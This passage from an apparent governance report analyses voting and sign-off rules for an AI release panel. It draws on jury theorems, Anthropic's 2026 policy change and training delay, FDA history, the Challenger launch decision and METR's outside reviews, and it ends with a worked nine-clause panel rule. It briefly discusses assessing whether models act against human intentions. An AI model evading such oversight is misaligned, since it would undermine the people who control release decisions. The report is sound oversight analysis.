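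Condorcet's theorem is about how often a group decides correctly, and it leaves out how much harm the wrong decisions do. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule for a committee choosing between two options in a more general setting. In models of this kind, the threshold depends on the stakes and on how often each option is the right one, and better-informed members get more weight. On the nine-member panel, an ordinary reviewer's switch to a stop vote multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 13.5. Suppose one specialist votes to stop dangerous models with probability 0.9 and safe ones with probability 0.05. The specialist's switch multiplies the odds by 171, about as much as two ordinary reviewers switching.

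Letting any single reviewer halt a release amounts to requiring unanimity for the release, which may be less safe than it seems. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) describes the problem in criminal juries. If a guilty verdict needs every juror, one juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that eleven colleagues can't all be wrong, and vote to convict too. When every juror reasons this way, a jury that must be unanimous can convict innocent people more often than one that decides by majority.

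The same reasoning applies to a release panel when one vote can stop a release. A worried reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight reviewers saw nothing wrong, which suggests a false alarm. If all nine want to minimise the same expected loss and think this through, each worried reviewer should vote to stop only about 55% of the time. The share of dangerous models released then rises from 0.03% to 2.7%, but the total loss falls from 0.58 to 0.45 because the panel stops fewer safe models.

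A five-vote rule instead gives reviewers a reason to vote to stop releases that look safe to them. A reviewer's vote matters only if four others vote to stop, which is already alarming. Reviewers who saw nothing wrong should therefore vote to stop about a quarter of the time, which cuts the loss from 0.67 to 0.37. When three votes are required, nobody gains by voting against their own judgement, and the loss stays at 0.11. This is a practical advantage of a well-chosen threshold, since a company can hardly ask its staff to vote against releases they consider safe.

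*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), an early reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, allows for mistrials or discussion among jurors and identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Reviewers do talk to each other, so a worried reviewer can show colleagues the test result instead of guessing what their votes imply. Discussion probably makes strategic voting a smaller problem on a panel than the calculation suggests.

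### Shared blind spots

These results also assume that reviewers judge independently, which is unrealistic when they all read the same test reports. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in many expert panels for this reason. A larger jury can interpret the shared evidence better, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

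Suppose the company's tests miss the danger in one dangerous model out of ten, so that reviewers vote as they would on a safe model. With three votes required, the expected loss rises from 0.11 to 0.34. Three is still the best threshold, but no voting rule could bring the loss below 0.25, even with a thousand reviewers reading the same reports. Halting more releases at random would not help either, because the panel would stop too many safe models for each dangerous one it caught.

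A company in this position should focus on finding different evidence. One outside team that runs its own tests may catch a danger that nine internal reviewers all missed. The panel shouldn't treat nine votes for release as nine separate assurances when they are all based on one test report.

### The case for letting releases proceed

Raising C is the most direct way to argue for a higher threshold. Anthropic expects frontier models to speed up scientific discovery and transform healthcare. If it is right, a needless halt could delay a treatment that the model would have helped to find, as well as reducing revenue. People harmed by such a delay rarely know it, so they don't complain, and a panel can easily overlook them.

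This argument is much stronger against a long halt than a short one. If a model would save a thousand lives a year, a two-week hold would lead to about 38 more deaths and a year's delay to a thousand. A panel could reasonably require fewer votes for a short hold than for a long one.

The other main argument is that competition lowers L. Suppose a competitor will soon release a similar model, so that 90% of the harm would happen anyway. A halt then prevents a loss of 5 instead of 50, and the best threshold rises from three votes to four. If the halt would also make the company lose its place at the frontier, a loss of ten times the original C, the best threshold would be five. So competition can justify the French threshold, but only with strong assumptions about both numbers, and the managers who supply those numbers usually want the release.

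In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development together.

The argument does leave out how one company's halt might change what rivals do. A halt might alarm regulators, or embarrass competitors into stopping too. The likelihood of this was one of the main disagreements when Anthropic changed its policy in 2026.

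### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

The main reason was competition. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

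Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have a similar effect.

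Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. He described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't make a compelling case that it is high. Anthropic had been in this position since May 2025, when it tightened its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He feared that outsiders would see a pause in these conditions as a false alarm.

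The nine-member panel also has a grey zone, at exactly three stop votes. That count implies an 8% chance of danger, which is enough to justify a halt but won't convince a rival who thinks the model is 92% likely to be safe. Karnofsky is probably right that a halt at this point would not set off a wider slowdown. The halt could still be justified, because the formula requires only that it prevent more loss than it causes. Whether it does depends on how much of the harm rivals would cause anyway.

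A less obvious objection to the old commitment was that it distorted the measurements. Crossing a threshold could trigger a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A panel could have the same problem if every stop vote counted towards a very expensive halt. Reviewers might avoid voting to stop, and managers might avoid running the tests that would give reviewers a reason to do so.

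In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they reacted negatively to the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubted that a report admitting high risk would provoke the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

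After studying the policy more closely, they became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar safeguards. They preferred honesty about these limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The new version kept existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk, including from some internal models, though Anthropic still largely judges itself. They concluded that whether the change is good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

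One of their suggestions was that Anthropic could have committed to getting its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They thought this would have relatively little downside. At present, Anthropic needs that approval only if its case for deployment relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it will also delay as needed to match them. This fits the formula, because when no reckless rival is about to cause the same harm, a halt prevents nearly all of L, so the company should stop on weaker evidence.

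### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted it.

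The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its other research.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than a longer delay to one run, because the effects of waiting with every model add up. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, the group's model predicts that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

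If the estimate of two to three days is right, the delay did little harm to Anthropic's competitive position. That weakens the argument about competition from rivals, at least as an objection to short halts of a single activity. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI didn't wait for an agreement with competitors either.

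But a delay that barely holds up rivals and customers also gives society almost no extra time to prepare. The value of Anthropic's six weeks depends on whether its security and alignment improve. A panel should judge its own halts the same way, by asking what the company will do during the halt that it couldn't have done otherwise. Lifland, who wants far more than a short delay, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, which no company's voting rule could provide.

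### Where silence means no

American drug regulation has tried both defaults. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. This was a halting rule with a single voter. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected around 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States.

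The halting rule worked in this case because one reviewer kept acting. If Kelsey had been ill or overworked, the drug could have gone on sale without anyone deciding that it was safe. Congress changed the default in 1962, so a company now needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug. The agency has target dates for its decisions, but if it misses one, the company still can't sell the drug without approval.

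This caution can do harm by delaying useful products. Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the fees that drug companies began paying the FDA in the 1990s to speed up its reviews. They estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years of life lost to drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000. Even with the least favourable figures, the gain from speed was two and a half times the loss.

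The FDA got this benefit without going back to the old default. Its silence still counted as a no, but with more staff and firmer deadlines, it left fewer applications unanswered. An AI company worried about the drawbacks of an approval rule could likewise give its reviewers more time and help before the launch date.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used much the same reasoning as that behind the formula to work out how strict drug trials should be. By convention, a trial has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. They found that the best figure would be roughly ten times as high for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, but lower than 2.5% for prostate cancer. A single threshold is therefore too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, and a fixed rule of five votes for every model would have the same defect.

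The comparison with drugs has limits. Drug reviewers usually have randomised trials, so they know p much better than an AI panel does. They also face different pressures. The public blames the FDA for approving a harmful drug but seldom notices when it delays a good one, so its staff have reason to be too cautious. A reviewer inside an AI company works for people who lose money from every delay, and is more likely to be too lenient.

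### Releases that nobody can undo

US drug law uses a halting rule for starting human trials and an approval rule for general sale. A company can generally begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after it notifies the FDA, unless the agency orders a hold, but it can't sell the drug to the public until the agency approves it. The difference makes sense because the first trials are small and closely observed, so doctors can stop them before most of the possible harm has happened.

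AI releases differ in the same way. If a company runs a model on its own computers and sells access, it can withdraw the model when something goes wrong. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model themselves, often after removing its safeguards. The company can stop offering the download, but it can't get the copies back.

L depends on how easily the company can reverse a release. Suppose a harmful release would cause a loss of 50 if nobody stopped it, but the company withdraws the model after a tenth of the damage. The loss is then 5, and the best threshold on the nine-member panel rises from three votes to four. If the company instead published the weights, and years of misuse brought the loss to 500, two votes should be enough to stop the release. These figures are again assumptions, but whatever the figures, it should take fewer votes to stop a release that is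 harder to reverse.

The simple formula also leaves out the value of waiting. A company that holds back the weights this month can still publish them next month, after learning more, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. This is a reason to halt a permanent release on even weaker evidence, provided the company will learn something in the meantime.

Selling access is only partly reversible. A company can cut off a user who has asked for help with a weapon, but the user keeps the answers. A thief who copies the weights makes the release permanent, and can do so before the model has any customers. This is one reason to settle security before training begins, as Anthropic's delay was meant to do. A panel that first votes when the model is ready for launch votes too late to address that risk.

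## Why a safety sign-off is not a vote of censure

The calculations for the nine-member panel mostly assumed that every reviewer had looked at the evidence. A deputy's censure vote counts even if the deputy has read nothing, because its authority comes from the people who elected the deputy. A safety sign-off, by contrast, has authority only if the signer has done the assessment or checked someone else's.

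### What a missing signature means

Suppose a company asks its biology specialist to sign a statement that a new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a weapon. On launch day the specialist may be satisfied with the test results, worried by them, or still testing. If the launch needs a signature, it goes ahead only if the specialist is satisfied. If it needs only that the specialist not object, it also goes ahead when the tests are unfinished, and nobody reading the file afterwards can tell whether the specialist was satisfied or still testing.

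A deputy who misses a censure vote only leaves the motion with one vote fewer, whereas an unfinished safety test leaves the people deciding on a release without a fact that the test was supposed to supply.

A defender of the French default could answer that silence is also evidence. If the specialist has read the results and knows the deadline, saying nothing probably means there is nothing to report. How good this answer is depends on how likely it is that the specialist has read them. Take the earlier assumptions that 5% of models are dangerous and that a halt is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes about 2%. Suppose a specialist who has read the results objects to 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and let r be the probability that the specialist has read them. If no objection arrives, the chance that the model is dangerous is

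0.05(1 − 0.9r) / [0.05(1 − 0.9r) + 0.95(1 − 0.05r)].

When r is 1, this comes to about 0.6%, and the release can go ahead. The figure stays below 2% only if r is above roughly 0.7. So a company can rely on silence if it is fairly sure the specialist has read the results, and the easiest way to be sure is to ask for a signature.

### Eight people who can't tell

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Few people can judge the tests in all three. On a nine-member panel with one biologist, the other eight votes on a biological risk may contain no information about it.

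The threshold of three votes out of nine did best when all the reviewers were equally able to spot a danger, but it does badly when only one of them can. Suppose the biologist votes to stop 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. The other eight can't tell the difference, and each votes to stop 10% of models, whatever the tests found. As before, a harmful release is 50 times as bad as a needless halt.

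| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models halted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stop votes | 99.5% | 0.07% | 2.49 |
| Three stop votes | 83% | 5% | 2.11 |
| The biologist must sign | 10% | 5% | 0.30 |

Releasing everything would produce a loss of 2.5, so under the French threshold this panel provides almost no benefit. Lowering the threshold to three barely helps, because the eight uninformed reviewers still outnumber the one informed reviewer.

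In practice the biologist would explain the problem to the others. If at least four of them always followed that advice, the five-vote rule would work as well as the biologist's signature. But the vote would add nothing to the biologist's judgement, and it would create a risk that fewer than four colleagues follow the advice.

A required signature is risky because one specialist can be mistaken, overcautious or easy to pressure. If two biologists had to sign and judged independently, the expected loss would fall to 0.12. False alarms also add up across fields. If the company required one signature in each of three fields, and each specialist wrongly refused 5% of the time, it would hold up 14% of safe models. That seems tolerable, because a specialist who refuses to sign can say which test is missing, and the hold can end once someone runs it.

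### The night before Challenger

In one well-documented case, managers overruled specialists before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had feared this the day before. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints. On the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past some of them. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold, hard ring to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge".

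At 8:45 that evening the engineers presented their charts to NASA managers by telephone. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against that advice.

George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the objection from Thiokol, the contractor, but added that he wouldn't launch over it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, thought the data didn't support Thiokol's conclusion. By his own account, he objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might then have to wait until April to launch.

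Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol's people left the call for about thirty. Roughly ten engineers and four managers were in the room. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from earlier flights. Both gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

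The four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. "I was never asked nor polled," Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended a launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

Reinartz's question worked like a halting rule, because the launch would go ahead unless somebody spoke up. He could infer little from the silence that followed. Boisjoly still thought the launch was unsafe, but he accepted that managers had the right to decide and saw no point in repeating what he had already tried. Hardy testified that nobody had stopped anyone from speaking. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the silence better evidence of agreement.

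An actual vote might have done better. Boisjoly recalled that the first recommendation was unanimous and that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. If all fourteen people at Thiokol had voted in secret and the ten engineers had kept to their original advice, a French-style motion to stop would have passed with two votes to spare. It would have failed if only the four managers had voted. Nobody knows how the quieter engineers would have voted, and Boisjoly acknowledged that some people had since said they would support the decision. The case shows how much depends on who gets a vote, rather than a fault in voting itself, and at Thiokol the managers settled who had a say when they stopped consulting the engineers.

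The Challenger case also doesn't show that signatures are enough. NASA's procedure required written certificates of flight readiness at every level, and Kilminster had signed Thiokol's on 9 January. That certificate omitted the problems with the O-rings, although NASA had classed them since 1982 as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After the call on 27 January, Kilminster also signed the recommendation to launch. His signature recorded management's decision. Certifying a finding about the O-rings would have required the signature of someone who had studied them and believed the finding.

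More senior managers then didn't learn the extent of the disagreement before the launch. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level and didn't mention it to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, when they spoke that night. William Lucas, who headed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard the next morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts. On this point the French procedure is better than NASA's was, since the official record names every deputy who votes for censure, even when the motion fails.

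### Having to prove that it will fail

Lund had trouble explaining why he changed his mind. In the past, he testified, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers couldn't prove it. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't because he didn't have the data. That should have been a reason to wait, but with the burden of proof reversed, the missing data counted in favor of launching.

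Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held. Boisjoly did have evidence of increased risk.

Earlier the same day, NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds, apparently without asking anyone to prove that the wind would cause an accident. But the joints had no written temperature limit, so the engineers had to argue for one overnight against people who wanted to launch. If a company decides before testing which results will block a release, its specialists don't have to argue for a limit under that pressure.

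Mulloy had a point, though. If engineers can stop a launch by saying they don't know enough, a shuttle may never fly, and a new model, which nobody understands completely, may never be released. But the engineers wanted only to stay within the range of temperatures at which shuttles had already flown, and in the first call that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting just until noon or the afternoon.

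The French rule requires deputies to find enough votes, but they don't have to prove anything, and their reasons can be as vague as they like. On a panel of engineers, finding votes is harder to separate from proving a case, because engineers are used to bringing data and a colleague whose vote they need will ask for it. Not For Private Gain reported that advice at OpenAI before the July 2026 incident said stopping the evaluation "was not required", which may reflect a similar reversal of the burden of proof.

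### Whose job is at stake

Article 26 of the French Constitution protects deputies from prosecution for the votes they cast, and a prime minister can't dismiss them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI leaders, and the company's leadership appoints them and can overrule them. Reviewers at any company depend on their employer for pay and promotion, and delaying a launch may annoy the people who decide both.

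Deputies aren't entirely free either. A party can refuse to nominate a rebel at the next election, and few Socialists defied their leaders over Lecornu. But a deputy's party may want the government to fall, whereas everyone above a company reviewer usually wants the launch. Thiokol as a whole was under the same pressure, and the commission concluded that its managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

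Companies can protect their staff to some extent. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public, and it shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. These commitments are useful, but a reviewer who concludes that a model isn't ready has neither reported a breach nor gone public. Any retaliation against such a reviewer is also hard to prove, because it may be no more than a slower promotion.

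Voting has an advantage over signatures because nine people with secret ballots are harder to pressure than one known signer. When a launch is waiting for one signature, managers know whose it is and can pressure that person, as Mason did with Lund. A company that relies on signatures therefore has to protect its signers much more carefully than one that relies on a vote.

### Trying again

Lecornu's opponents failed to censure his government in October 2025 and could try again in January 2026 because it was still in office. A panel that fails to stop a company from releasing a model's weights cannot try again once the weights are published.

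Even in the French parliament, a second chance to censure the government may help less than it seems. The January motion did slightly worse than the October one because few deputies had learned anything in between that changed their minds. By contrast, every month of deployment produces evidence about how people misuse a model and whether its safeguards work, so a panel that votes again in the spring could have good reasons to reach a different result. A second vote only helps if the company can still withdraw the model.

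### Outsiders who can look but not vote

French voters can replace the deputies who kept a bad government in office, but the people a dangerous model would harm have no such power over the reviewers who approved its release, and most of them will never know who the reviewers were. General Kutyna of the Rogers Commission told Mulloy that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing over whether an airliner's wing was going to fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

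The public can act through governments, which pass laws and, in the EU, can order a company to withdraw a model. But governments need evidence, and the companies hold most of it. Anthropic has recently begun to let outside assessors see more of its evidence.

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate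 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Suppose these reviewers had sat on a release panel. They might well have declined to vote for a halt, since they thought the risk was probably low. But they would also have had to refuse to sign a statement that the company had ruled out misalignment. Both answers would have been honest, but under the French default only their answer on the halt would have counted.

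An assessor's conclusion can depend on how much evidence it has seen. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate AI research. It would probably have disagreed with the company based on that report alone, but other evidence persuaded it to agree. In November it assessed the same risk again, this time with extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

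On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have much better access than before, similar to an employee's. The team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR had agreed to older terms for the review published five days after the announcement, so Anthropic still had the right to block its publication but didn't use it.

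Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers now have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

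Anthropic also works with two other outside evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with more, including Hugging Face. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to evaluate its models and stress-test its safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain, the separate framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with the law commits only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

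None of these assessors has a vote on a release, and a release isn't delayed if they don't respond. Under Anthropic's policy, when a Risk Report goes to outside review, the reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic hopes the reviews will be finished before the board looks at a report, which would at least let directors read them first.

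*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about revocation seems the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Still, expelling assessors who had just published something critical would embarrass Anthropic, and that gives the assessors a little of the protection that deputies get from the constitution.

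Giving the assessors a vote might not help. Two assessors on a panel of eleven would lose to nine employees, and they would share the blame for releases they had opposed. They may have more influence if they publish their findings and leave the decision to people the public can hold responsible for it.

### Boards and running deployments

The comparison with censure works much better for a board of directors. Directors decide what the company should do about test results that specialists have certified, and there is no reason to give one director's opinion on that question more weight than another's. Managers can't normally dismiss directors. If a director misses the meeting, the board loses a vote but no evidence, provided that the specialists have already signed.

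This depends on the directors actually being independent. In September 2026, every member of OpenAI's nonprofit board except Zico Kolter also sat on the board of the corporation it is supposed to oversee, according to the Not For Private Gain campaign. Two recently appointed directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated oversight staff, so its part-time directors may depend on management for most of what they know. A deputy who had to rely on the prime minister's office for information about the government would be in a similar position.

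The censure rule also suits a deployment that is already running with known risks. Specialists have assessed the model, people rely on it, and the company can still switch it off. If a panel fails to reach a majority for stopping it, the model keeps running under findings that somebody has already signed. The panel can vote again when it learns more.

Known risks need watching, however, because people get used to them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to the seals. Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and the officials above him didn't know it existed. Each safe return made the next waiver easier to grant, although the joint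 had not improved. A panel that lets a deployment continue by default should therefore see every waiver. If the safeguards have changed or somebody has found a way around them, the old sign-off no longer applies to the model people are using, and the specialists need to assess that model again.

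## A worked rule for a nine-member release panel

A company could keep the French default for deployments already running and reverse it for first releases. The illustrative rule below does this for a panel of nine. As far as outsiders can tell, no AI company uses it.

| Clause | Where it comes from | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before first release, a named specialist signs for each area of danger. Votes cannot replace a missing signature. | Engineering sign-offs | Releasing a model with a risk that nobody has assessed |
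| 2. Five of the nine members must also vote yes. | An approval rule with the French denominator | A few members approving a launch while the rest are away |
| 3. After release, five votes end the deployment. | The French censure motion | A few members shutting down a service that people rely on |
| 4. Any three members can suspend a deployment at once for 12 days. The suspension lapses unless five members confirm it, which ends the deployment. | The three-vote threshold calculated earlier, and Article 36 of the French Constitution | Harm continuing while the panel looks for a fifth vote |
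| 5. Two members must sign a motion to end a deployment. | The French one-tenth requirement | One member forcing vote after vote |
| 6. Voting starts 48 hours after every member has the complete evidence. Suspensions need no wait. | The French waiting period | Votes on results that arrived the night before |
| 7. Each year, a member may sign three motions and two suspensions per model. | The French limit on motions | Opponents wearing the panel down |
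| 8. The vote never affects the chief executive's job. | A break with Article 49.3 | Members accepting a release to keep the chief executive |
| 9. Members who don't vote give a written reason. If it is "not enough evidence", the company must run the missing test. | Bentham's list of "neuter" votes | Unfinished tests passing unnoticed |

The specialists sit outside the panel. They certify what the tests found, and the nine members decide what to do about it. A signature covers only the version the specialist assessed, so a major change to the model or a loosened safeguard needs new signatures and a new vote.

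Some French clauses need adjusting for a panel of nine. One tenth of nine is less than one, so copying the French requirement exactly would let any member file a motion alone. The 48-hour wait starts when the evidence is complete, not when someone files a motion, as in France, so a manager who sends a result late delays the launch. During the wait, an unreleased model stays unreleased, and a released one keeps running unless three members suspend it.

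Vacant seats should lower the number of votes needed to end a deployment, as they do in France, but not the number needed to approve one. With seven seats filled, ending a deployment would take four votes, and approving one would still take five. Managers would then gain nothing by driving out a critic or leaving the seat empty.

The suspension also has a French precedent. Under Article 36 of the constitution, in the Constitute Project's translation, ministers can declare a state of siege, which gives the army police powers, but it ends after twelve days unless Parliament extends it. The panel's vote on a suspended deployment stays open for the full twelve days, and absent members can vote in writing.

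Three members can also suspend a release between its approval and its launch. Because each member may sign only two suspensions a year, three opponents can keep a model offline for at most 24 days, and all nine members together for at most 72. The limit shouldn't apply to suspensions that respond to a new incident or a change the company has made, just as France's limit on signing censure motions doesn't apply to motions under Article 49.3.

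Five yes votes may be too few to approve a release. Under the earlier assumptions, a model with its specialist's signature still has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If four of the nine members vote no, that chance rises to 11% under the odds used earlier for the panel, far above the 2% at which stopping is worthwhile. If three vote no, it rises only to 0.9%, so on these numbers the panel should require six yes votes.

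The calculation probably overstates how much the four no votes add, because the members have read the same reports as the specialist. But a company that wants to publish a model's weights should require even more yes votes, since it can't recall the weights by suspending the model. If a harmful release is 500 times as bad as a needless halt, a 0.2% chance of danger justifies stopping. Three no votes should then be enough to block the release, so it should need seven yes votes.

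### Three cases

Take the split from the first example in this report: four members against a model, two in favour and three who don't vote.

**Before release.** All the specialists have signed, and the last results reached the members on Monday morning, so voting opens on Wednesday morning. The release gets only two of the five yes votes it needs, so it waits. One of the three missing members is ill. The other two write that the company hasn't finished testing whether users can get around the safeguards, so the company has to finish that test.

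If the test goes badly, the specialist for that area withdraws the signature, and the panel can't release the model, however it votes. If the test goes well and all three missing members then vote yes, the release passes by five votes to four. Three of the four opponents can still delay it for 12 days, and then for another 12, but the four need a fifth vote to stop it.

**After release.** Now suppose the model has been on sale for two months when a report of misuse divides the panel in the same way. Two members file a motion to end the deployment, and the model keeps running during the 48-hour wait. The motion gets four votes, one short, so the deployment continues. Three of the four then suspend it, and the service stops that day. (They would have done better to suspend it first and use the wait to win over colleagues.)

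The 12 days give the three missing members time to read the evidence. If the model is dangerous and each votes to end the deployment with probability 0.6, the chance of a fifth vote is 94%. If the model is safe and each votes to end it with probability 0.1, the chance is 27%. If nobody joins the four, the service resumes after 12 days.

On a Saturday night, the company learns that attackers are using the model to break into hospital networks. It can reach only five of the panel's nine members.

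1. Three of the five sign a suspension, and the deployment stops at once.
2. On Monday night, 48 hours after the five received the evidence, four of them vote to end the deployment and one votes against. The motion needs five of nine, so the deployment stays suspended but has not ended.
3. On Thursday one absent member returns, and on Saturday, after the 48-hour wait, votes to end it. That is the fifth vote, and the deployment ends. To bring the model back, the company needs new signatures and five yes votes.
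4. If none of the four absent members had voted to end it, the service would have resumed after 12 days.

The low threshold for suspensions matters most at night and on holidays. If each member has an even chance of being reachable, at least three are reachable 91% of the time, but at least five are reachable only 50% of the time. If the company can reach only two members, its executives can still withdraw the model, because the rule doesn't require a vote for a voluntary withdrawal.

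### Does the panel slow urgent fixes?

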